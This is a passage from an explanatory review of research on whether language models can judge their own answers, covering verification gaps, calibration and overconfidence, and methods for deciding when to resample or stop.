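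- **Numbers:** the model sees a list of whole numbers and a rule such as "is prime". The reference set is again complete.
- **Programs:** the model sees a programming problem from HumanEval+, a benchmark with thorough tests. The researchers collected 2,464 candidate programs, of which 1,560 passed those tests.
- **Synonyms:** the model sees a definition and an example sentence. The reference set comes from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning but lacks some real synonyms.

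The main results come from four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, which had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

| Model size (parameters) | Words: judging F1 | Words: enumerating F1 | Numbers: judging F1 | Numbers: enumerating F1 | Programs: judging F1 | Correct programs that its tests admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 33% |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 19% |
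| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 29% |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 42% |

On the word task, scores rose with scale from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for enumerating, so the gap narrowed only from 0.34 to 0.29. The models did not have to recall anything, because all 15 words were in the prompt. Part of the difficulty was copying words and deciding when to stop. With a form that had a true-or-false entry for every word, the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it achieved by judging one word at a time.

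The test suites rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones (their recall). The best suite-writer had an F1 score of 0.59, against 0.90 for judging. One problem called for a function that separates groups of parentheses and did not mention malformed input. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a test that required an error message for malformed input, so the benchmark's own solution failed. Of that model's 164 suites, 115 rejected the benchmark's solution because their expected results were wrong.

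The synonym results show the same pattern: the largest model has an F1 of 0.79 for judging and 0.19 for listing. But these results are less reliable, because a model loses points for listing a real synonym that is missing from WordNet.

### When a rule or more reasoning closes the gap

Models do much better when they can write down a rule and let a computer apply it. On the word task, Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models to turn the rule into a short program, then ran the programs on the 15 words. F1 was between 0.98 and 1.00. The models could express what was acceptable as code but could not reliably produce the full list in one go. This test was easy in one respect, because the prompt stated the rule, whereas a request for a good retirement speech doesn't come with one.

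Reasoning before answering also helps. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for enumerating words and 0.93 for judging them without reasoning, and 0.98 on both with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning raised the enumerating score to 0.96, close to its judging score of 1.00. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word before it writes the list.

Reasoning helped less reliably with test suites, where the model has to work out the correct behaviour from a description. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the F1 of Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its judging score of 0.96. GPT-5.1's suites did not improve. Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning on synonyms, which have no rule to apply. They also had to leave out Google's Gemini 3 models because users cannot turn off their reasoning. The large gaps in the table therefore apply to models used with reasoning off, which is no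 longer how all models are used.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

One synonym task was to list words that mean "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies". WordNet lists "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model included the first two, left out "pilot" and added several others, such as "copy". A reviewer reading the model's list can question "copy", but has to think of "pilot" to notice that it is missing.

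Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer who could ask an infallible expert whether any given word belongs would have this problem. The reviewer can find every wrong inclusion by asking about each word on the list. But if two possible answer keys differ only in a word the reviewer never thinks to ask about, the expert's replies are the same for both, so the reviewer cannot be sure the list is complete. A reviewer who knew there should be three words could tell that one was missing, but not which one.

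In a test to measure the effect, models had to repair correct synonym lists that had been altered by either adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the wrong words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model caught 86% and restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to lists that were already complete.

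GPT-5.1 seemed to do better on the word task, where it could see all the candidates. It caught planted wrong words in 94% of cases and restored missing words in 64%, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that needed none. After subtracting such false alarms, its advantage was 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and the 9-point advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

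Drawing more samples did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues had models write ten lists for the same request, pooled them, and asked the same models to judge each entry. The pool contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers. The filtered lists were no better overall than a single list, partly because the models were much worse at judging their own borderline suggestions than the candidates the researchers prepared.

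Omissions from a list can lower a model's accuracy when the list is used as an answer key for training. The researchers trained a small model to name a number that fits a rule, and rewarded it using either a complete key or one written by a model. It reached 97.2% accuracy with the complete key and 95.3% with the model-written one, which contained 93% of the right answers. On synonyms, it scored 91.1% with WordNet's key and 72.6% with a model-written key that contained only 51% of WordNet's answers. This larger gap is partly an artefact, because WordNet was also used to score the trained model.

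A known correct answer can reveal errors in a model's answer key. Among the test suites that Qwen models wrote, those that accepted the benchmark's own solution wrongly rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs. But only 20% to 39% of the suites accepted that solution. For the 14-billion-parameter model, correcting the expected results with the output of the benchmark's solution raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. A single good answer is much less informative for open-ended tasks, because it does not determine what other good answers should look like.

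### Scoring an answer against unseen ones

To estimate a quantile score, a scorer needs only the share of alternatives that are no better than the answer, not a complete list. If the reference distribution is the model's own, overlooking a rare answer changes the estimate only slightly. If the model in the bakery example forgot "Second Rise" when scoring "Flour & Salt", it would estimate a quantile score of 100% instead of 95%. In general, if a scorer overlooks answers with a total probability of ε and gets everything else right, its estimate is off by at most ε.

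The same omission matters more for deciding whether to try again. The true chance that another attempt will be better is 5%, but the model would estimate it as zero and might never try again.

Omissions can also cause larger errors when the reference is the acceptable set, with every member counting equally. Suppose 400 names would suit the bakery and 100 of them are better than "Flour & Salt", so its true score is 75%. If the model can generate only 40 suitable names, two of them better, it would estimate 95%. If it mostly missed worse names, its estimate would be too low. Without the missing names, the model has no way to determine the direction of the error.

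These results do not rule out an accurate internal estimate. Someone who has marked a thousand essays can often place a new one without listing the others, and a scorer could likewise learn to predict the share directly. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging a given answer than at producing all the acceptable ones, which favours this kind of scorer. But the scorer would also have to estimate how common better answers are, and such estimates can be far off. Opus 4.7 gave 92% for something it did once in five attempts. Drawing even a few real answers would provide a check on the estimate.

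## Can a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Most research on self-evaluation tests only whether an evaluator can separate right answers from wrong ones on questions with an answer key, which is easier than estimating a quantile score. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced two methods for this and tested them on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short Python programs and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

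### Asking whether an answer is true

The model first answers a question, such as who was the first US president. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a "proposed answer" and offers two options, (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Researchers read it from the model's output probabilities, so the model doesn't have to put its confidence into words.

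Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is right, was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration, and did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones. With the examples, the largest model's answers that had a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

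The models judged their own answers less accurately than answers written by people. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. One likely reason is that a model's mistakes are answers it rates as plausible, since it would rarely produce them otherwise.

In another version of the test, the model sees five of its own answers before judging one of them. Asked about the third US president, it might see Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, then judge whether Monroe is right. The five answers are a small sample of those the model could give. Seeing them improved the model's judgments significantly on short-answer tasks, but less on programs and mathematics solutions. Short answers often repeat, so five of them give some indication of which answer the model produces most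 often. Long answers are rarely identical, which may explain the smaller benefit.

Seeing other answers doesn't always help a model judge its own. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew four answers per question from Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When the models could see the other answers while judging one, PaLM 2's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.69, while GPT-3's rose from 0.48 to 0.51, which is still about chance.

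### Predicting success before answering

The model predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question, gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share of answers that were right. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions together.

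| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The trivia-trained predictor did very well on arithmetic but transferred weakly to other new tasks. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than always guessing 50% would achieve. Training on more kinds of task also helped on GSM8K, which is the better test of transfer because neither version of the predictor had trained on those problems.

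The predictor did respond to information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, even though the predictor had been trained on questions without articles.

A predictor can do well by recognising hard questions, without any information about the particular model. To test whether the predictors also used such information, the researchers compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions only it got right and 41% to those only model B got right. Model B gave 48% to the questions only it got right and 41% to A's. The predictors therefore contained some information specific to each model,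 but differences of five and seven points are small.

P(IK) also gives every answer to a question the same score, since it depends only on the question. It can help a model decide when to say "I don't know", but not which of its answers to keep.

### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested that choice directly. They had each model generate several answers to a question at a temperature of 0.7, then pick one after seeing them all. The generation score was the accuracy of an answer chosen at random, and the discrimination score was the accuracy of the model's pick. If a model can recognise its better answers, its pick should be more accurate than the random one.

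Across 14 models, choosing among their own answers usually didn't improve accuracy. On average, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.0 on trivia, and raised it by 0.1 on TruthfulQA. The only two statistically significant gains were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. The small Llama 2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose.

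The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, went from 93.6% to 94.3% on GSM8K. Extra worked examples and reasoning did not consistently help the Llama 2 chat models, which had done poorly at choosing. The paper's null hypothesis was that models are no better at choosing than at generating, so its many non-significant results do not prove that models have no advantage at choosing.

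The wrong answers in these tests were the models' own mistakes. When the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the models picked the right answer far more often. A model that can't tell which of two plausible dates is correct can still reject a date as the answer to a question about a person.

### Why the two results can both be true

Kadavath and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, while Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question. As in Landesberg's test of GPT-5, recognising hard questions helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones only when answers to different questions are pooled.

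Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the remaining ten right half the time. It scores each answer by the model's success rate on that question. With one answer per question, the scores have an AUROC of 0.99. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so the scores don't help choose between them, and accuracy stays at 65%. Even perfect selection could reach only 70%, because the choice of answer matters only on the ten mixed questions.

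This also affects how to interpret the high accuracy of answers with a P(True) above 50%, because keeping only those answers can raise accuracy by dropping hard questions. Jiang and colleagues counted every question. Their measurements are compatible with those of Kadavath and colleagues, but the conclusions partly conflict. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that models are better at checking answers than producing them, but their results don't establish this for answers to the same question.

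Ren and colleagues measured both skills in the same experiment. GPT-3 gave a truthful answer 72% of the time when it chose from a list of candidates, and 68% when it scored each candidate separately and kept the best. But the probability it gave its choice was no better than chance at identifying which questions it had answered truthfully (AUROC 0.48).

When a model compares candidate answers, the winner's probability can be a poor guide to whether it is right. If three of four candidates are right, they may split the probability between them, so the winner looks doubtful. If all four are wrong, one of them still gets the highest probability. Adding "none of the above" to the list raised PaLM 2's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.73. The researchers recommend using the comparison to choose an answer, then scoring that answer on its own to decide whether to trust it.

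### Checking its own work and other models' work

A model's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it checks answers and how well it produces them. If the gap is large, the model can improve its results by generating many answers and discarding those that fail its own check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. One model solved a problem, and a verifier reasoned about the solution before labelling it correct or incorrect. The verifier was the same model, another model from the same family (such as a larger Llama 3) or a model from a different family.

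They measured the benefit as:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of those that the verifier accepts are right, the verifier gain is 15 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even if 90% of the answers are right and its judgments are therefore 90% accurate. The researchers checked the measure by having models try again until the verifier accepted an answer, with up to ten attempts. Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

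Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. Models also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own, which may be related to self-preference.

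A model that is good at checking may still gain little from a separate self-check. Models trained to reason often check their work while solving a problem, so the mistakes that remain are the ones those checks missed. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These two older families gained more from a separate self-check. With only four families to compare, this explanation is plausible but not certain.

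### Why some answers are easier to check

A completed Sudoku is easy to check. The checker confirms that each row, column and box of a standard grid contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are unchanged. Solving the puzzle can take a long search with many wrong turns, which the checker doesn't have to repeat. Lu and colleagues found relatively high verifier gains on Sudoku, another logic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems.

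A model has no such shortcut when it checks a fact from memory. If it answers the rodeo question with "Wyoming", nothing in the answer reveals the mistake. To catch it, the model has to recall that the right answer is Idaho, and if it could recall that, it would probably have given that answer. Verifier gains were lower on the benchmarks that depend on knowledge.

Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

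After the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked for it. But when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new one, because the training text did not include a statement that the old one was now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4 with the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures have different baselines, because random guessing would be right half the time when checking a score but would almost never produce the right one.

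Checking was still useful. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

This is compatible with the low gains Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, including the right answer, but a model that checks its own attempts may never generate the right answer. It is also likely to find its own wrong attempts more convincing than altered scores from someone else.

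### Overconfidence during long tasks

A model working on a long task has to judge its progress before there is a finished answer to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. The models could run up to 70 commands per task. They estimated their probability of eventually succeeding after each command and gave a final estimate after submitting their work.

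All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models using extended reasoning did no better than the others. Four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting than after their first command.

The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in a task, then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so by the late steps it differed less between the two groups. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the loss when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

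Overconfidence can cost a model money even when the model uses its estimates sensibly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Half of the contracts were beyond the model's ability, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

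The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since it did not get better at telling which ones it could complete.

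### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model how confident it is, the usual method, may not be the best way to tell whether its answer is right. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required, their ability to do it and how pleasant it was.

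Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did, while pleasantness and similar ratings added little. Using the best single rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on model type and task difficulty. This somewhat overstates the gain, because it compares confidence with whichever rating turned out best.

Effort ratings were most useful on tasks that required reasoning. Confidence and ability were more often the best predictors when the model had to retrieve a fact, possibly because failing to recall something takes no more effort than recalling it. Effort ratings remained informative after the researchers accounted for the length of the question and answer and for an outside rating of the task's difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings seem to depend on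 the model as well as the task.

The researchers also let models decline hard questions. The table shows accuracy on the questions that they chose to answer.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 28.2% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| May decline | 32.2% | 44.8% | 52.5% |
| Consider confidence first | 35.2% | 45.6% | 52.8% |
| Consider effort first | 39.4% | 45.7% | 53.0% |
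| Consider confidence, effort and ability first | 41.5% | 45.8% | 53.2% |

Thinking about effort helped Claude considerably but made little difference to the other two models. Gemini's ratings before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it rarely acted on them. Reflection may also have improved some of the answers, so better decisions about when to decline may not explain the whole increase.

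### When several answers are right

Telling right answers from wrong ones is a coarser skill than ranking acceptable answers. An evaluator that scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 has a perfect AUROC. But if ten retirement speeches are all acceptable, it gives them the same score and can't help someone choose one. Similarly, two programs can pass every test even though one is much easier to read and maintain.

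Most of the experiments above did not test this finer skill. An exception is the MT-Bench part of Jiang and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 gave responses to open-ended instructions a grade out of ten. When the models chose among their own responses, the average grade fell by 0.06 points. Llama 3 70B improved the most, from 8.60 to 8.79, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' mistakes were harder to predict on subjective tasks than on objective ones, even with the best rating for each type of task. Answer quality is also harder to judge reliably on open-ended tasks. When Ren and colleagues extended their method to summaries of Reddit posts, they had no answer key and judged quality with a reward model, which predicted human ratings correctly only 71% of the time.

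## Can a model tell whether it would do better by starting over?

To decide whether to try again, a model has to judge how its answer compares with the others it could have given. In an early direct test, Manvi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make this judgment after seeing only the current answer.

### Asking the model after each answer

After the model finished an answer, the researchers asked it "Would you do better if you started over?" and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They divided the probability of "No" by the combined probability of the two replies. The result is the model's estimate of the chance that a new attempt would be no better.

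The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the prompt and its answer, so it only has to produce one more token. A separate reward model would take up extra memory and have to process both from the beginning.

To train the model, the researchers needed pairs of its own answers to the same prompt. They took prompts from real conversations on LMSYS, a service where people chat with language models, and had Llama write two answers to each. ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on about a million preferences and ratings, scored both. If the scores differed by more than 0.01, one answer won and the other lost. Otherwise they tied, which happened in about 40% of pairs. Llama then learned to reply "No" after answers that had won or tied and "Yes" after answers that had lost. The target is:

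P(win or tie) = P( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ≥ −0.01 )

This is the quantile score, with ArmoRM's score r as the quality function and a small margin so that answers of nearly equal quality count as equal.

### How ties affect the score

Suppose that two answers to a prompt tie with probability t. Both come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to win when they don't tie. Averaged over the model's answers to the prompt, the probability is:

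P(win or tie) = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

With 40% ties, the average is 0.70. Only about 30% of new attempts would be noticeably better than the answer they replace.

If differences of up to ten marks count as ties, the ten retirement speeches happen to give the same figures, with a tie rate of 40% and an average score of 0.70. Speech E's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because only speeches A and B are now clearly better than it.

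Scores are higher on easy prompts because the model gives nearly the same answer every time, as it does when asked for the capital of France. If 96% of pairs of answers tie, the average score is 0.98, and another attempt would rarely produce a better answer. Scores are also high when a prompt is so hard that all the model's answers are equally wrong, so a high score is a reason to stop trying even though the answer may be bad.

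### Choosing the best of 16

Manvi and colleagues first tested whether the scores ranked answers correctly. Llama wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and different evaluators each picked one.

| Who picked the answer | AlpacaEval: win rate against GPT-4 | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 21.2% | 84.2% |
| Llama, without the training | 24.4% | 86.7% |
| A conventional reward model trained on the same pairs | 33.2% | 87.7% |
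| Llama, after the training | 33.8% | 91.0% |
| ArmoRM, which supplied the labels | 36.3% | 92.6% |

Without training, Llama achieved about 20% of ArmoRM's improvement over random choice on AlpacaEval and 30% on GSM8K. After training, it achieved more than 80% on both. Llama clearly outperformed the conventional reward model only on GSM8K, which was not part of the training data.

Training on only about 600 preferences helped a lot, bringing Llama to 29.6% on AlpacaEval and 88.6% on GSM8K. Llama probably already had much of the knowledge it needed, and the training taught it to use that knowledge to judge whether it would do better by starting over. In the same small test, a version that ignored ties ranked answers about equally well, so ties matter mainly for deciding when to stop.

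The training data used ArmoRM's scores to determine which answers were better, so Llama may have learned some of ArmoRM's mistakes along with its preferences. The GSM8K result is reassuring on this point because correctness was based on an answer key. But the experiment covered one small model from 2024, and only one of the two tests was open-ended.

### Deciding when to stop

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers even when none is better than the first. Manvi and colleagues use the score Llama gives its own answers to decide how many to generate. Llama writes one answer. If that answer scores below a chosen threshold, Llama writes another, then two more, then four, then eight. It stops after any round in which an answer reaches the threshold, or after 16 answers, and returns the one with the highest score.

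For comparison, the researchers also tried using ArmoRM's score to decide when to stop, and fixing the number of answers in advance. They used Llama's trained score to pick the final answer in every case, so the differences in GSM8K accuracy come only from the stopping rule.

| What decided when to stop | About 2 answers | About 4 answers | About 7 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 87.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% (with 8) |
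| ArmoRM's score | 87.9% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Llama's own score | 89.9% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

When Llama used its own score to decide whether to start over, it needed an average of 2.2 answers to match the accuracy of always generating eight. Using ArmoRM's score for this decision was hardly better than generating a fixed number of answers, although ArmoRM was the best at choosing among 16 finished answers.

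ArmoRM was bad at deciding when to stop because its score measures how good an answer is, while the decision depends on how good the next one is likely to be. In the earlier example, a model's speeches earn between 5 and 20 marks on one prompt and between 80 and 95 on another. If the model stopped only when a speech earned at least 50 marks, it would use up all its attempts on the first prompt, even if its first speech earned 20. On the second prompt, it would always stop after one attempt, even if that speech was its worst. No single threshold works for both prompts. A reward model might do better if the rule took into account how widely the scores of several answers varied, but Manvi and colleagues tested only a fixed threshold.

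The most striking result came from also changing the temperature. Llama wrote its first answer at temperature zero and later ones at higher temperatures, which were meant to produce more variety. With a threshold of 0.92, it wrote only 1.2 answers per problem on average and achieved 73.5% of the gain from writing 16. Raising the threshold to 0.98 increased the average to 3.7 answers and the share of the gain to 97.1%.

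Some of the 73.5% probably comes from the temperature rather than self-evaluation. The gain is measured from the accuracy of a random answer, and on mathematics problems a model's answer at temperature zero is often more accurate than a random one. With the same threshold but no temperature changes, the model wrote 1.4 answers on average and achieved 55.9% of the gain. Always writing two answers and keeping the better one gave 51.5%.

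The threshold can also stop sampling when further attempts would probably include a better answer. If the scores were well calibrated, an answer at exactly 0.92 would have an 8% chance of losing to any one new attempt, but a 71% chance of losing to at least one of 15. Stopping there reduced accuracy only slightly on GSM8K, where a solution that ArmoRM rates higher often has the same final result.

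Llama could make these savings without judging precisely how each answer compares with the others it could give. A model that recognised only which prompts were easy or hopeless could also save many attempts, since nearly all answers to those prompts tie. The best-of-16 results show that Llama could also rank its answers to the same prompt, but the researchers did not test whether a score of, say, 0.8 meant an 80% chance.

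### Judging answers before they are finished

A model can save more computation if it abandons a bad answer early. Manvi and colleagues included answers cut off at random points in the training data, each with the same label as the complete answer it came from. Llama could then estimate how an unfinished answer would compare with a fresh one, allowing for the different ways the unfinished answer might continue.

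On AlpacaEval, Llama started 16 answers, paused after a fixed number of tokens, and finished only the most promising ones. Complete answers averaged about 450 tokens.

| Answers finished | Chosen at random | Chosen after 64 tokens | Chosen after 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 25.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Finishing all 16 answers gave a win rate of 33.8%. Dropping 12 of them after 128 tokens lowered the win rate only slightly, to 33.2%, and cut the tokens generated by 56%. The first quarter or so of an answer evidently contains a good deal of information about how it will compare with the others. Unlike the stopping rule, this method always begins with 16 answers and only has to rank them.

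*ZIP-RC*, a method published in December 2025, extends the idea by predicting an answer's remaining length as well as its quality. It trains the model to make these predictions using the logits of spare tokens, which are in the model's vocabulary but never used in text. At every token of the answer, these logits give a joint distribution over the final reward and the remaining length, with no extra computation.

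The software uses these predictions to decide which unfinished answers to continue and whether to start new ones. It weighs the expected reward of the best answer against the total computation and the waiting time. If two unfinished solutions each have a 70% chance of being right, but one needs 200 more tokens and the other needs 5,000, the first is more worth continuing.

The full distribution of rewards matters because only the best answer counts. If two attempts are each certain to earn a reward of 0.5, the better one earns 0.5. If each has an even chance of earning 0 or 1, and the outcomes are independent, the better one earns 0.75 on average. A single attempt averages 0.5 in both cases, so predicting only the average would not show that a second attempt helps only in the second case. A model's real attempts are not fully independent, since they often share the same misunderstanding.

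On sets of mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, *ZIP-RC* improved accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting, which generates several solutions and returns the most common result. *ZIP-RC* used the same amount of computation or less on average. Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly, so we can learn little from this comparison about essays or plans.

### Agents that choose among their own attempts

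Much recent work concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other tools. One attempt can involve dozens of commands, and an evaluator has to judge the whole record. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a project led from Stanford, presents a method for choosing among such attempts without training the evaluator.

The judge sees two attempts and scores each on a 20-point scale. The researchers average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 18, and gives another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 10. The most likely score is 15 for both, but the averages are 16.2 and 13. The researchers repeat the scoring several times and ask separately whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the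 output has the right form, and whether the record shows errors.

Ordinary scoring produced ties in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent performs at a computer's command line, and averaging removed them. In one case, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query, but only one had checked the new query against the original on the real database. An ordinary five-point judge scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied the two in the other 88. With averaging on a 20-point scale, it scored the correct attempt higher in 77 runs and the faulty one higher in 23. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices in total, so averaging broke most of the ties correctly.

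The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attempts, so Kwok and colleagues compare only some of the pairs. They first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first place and once in second, which offsets any preference the judge has for one position. They then compare every attempt with the k leaders. For N attempts, this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 attempts and three leaders, that is 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

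The project's main test on Terminal-Bench used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts by GPT-5.5, so it did not test self-evaluation. But the project also had DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among five of its own attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The success rate rose from about 79% for a single attempt to 88.0%. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 88.0% figure from the project's release.

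Sun and colleagues also report that all five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered only on the remaining 36. Choosing at random would have succeeded on about 20 of those, and DeepSeek's choices succeeded on about 28. A perfect judge would have succeeded on all 36, so DeepSeek achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over random choice.

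This is a better result than most in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where choosing among their own answers rarely helped models. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a newer model, but it also judged different material. The record of an attempt contains error messages and test results, which may reveal a mistake the model did not notice while working, whereas a short answer to a trivia question contains no such evidence. The method of comparison may matter too. *V1* (2026) found that models choosing among their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems did up to 10% better when they compared solutions in pairs than when they scored each one separately.

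DeepSeek had an easier task than Llama in one respect, because it had access to the alternatives. It had to identify the best of five attempts but did not have to estimate whether a sixth would be better.

A model can also check an attempt by testing the files it produced, rather than only reading its record. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge the same DeepSeek attempts both ways. When it only read and scored the records, it picked a successful attempt on 24 of the 36 tasks, and 139 of its 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it worked out what the task required and ran checks on the files from each attempt, it picked a successful attempt on 30.

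The second figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted a task as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, which favours a method that produces ties. Running the checks took tens of minutes per attempt, while generating an attempt took about three minutes in their setup. When checking takes this much longer, someone with limited time has to choose between one careful check and several new attempts.

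### Agents that revise too much

Agents often revise their work instead of starting over, and for each revision they have to make a similar judgment about whether another change would be an improvement. The startup TryAI tested this with drawings, as reported in IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each copied the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*. They could choose colours, set the pressure, draw strokes, smudge and erase. They could stop at any time to compare the canvas with the original and decide what to fix. A program measured how closely each drawing matched the structure of the original.

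All eight drawings scored lower at the end than at their peak. Gemini reviewed its *Mona Lisa* 22 times. The drawing's score peaked around the fifth review, then fell as Gemini kept editing. Claude reviewed its version 27 times, and the score barely changed after the fifth review.

Some drop from the peak is expected, because if a drawing's score just went up and down over 20 versions, the last version would rarely be the best. The many reviews after the fifth that brought no improvement are stronger evidence. The similarity score is also an imperfect measure of a good drawing, and a model might have given up some similarity to make a drawing that looked better to people. But these models could see the picture they were copying, so they had a much clearer standard than a model writing a speech.

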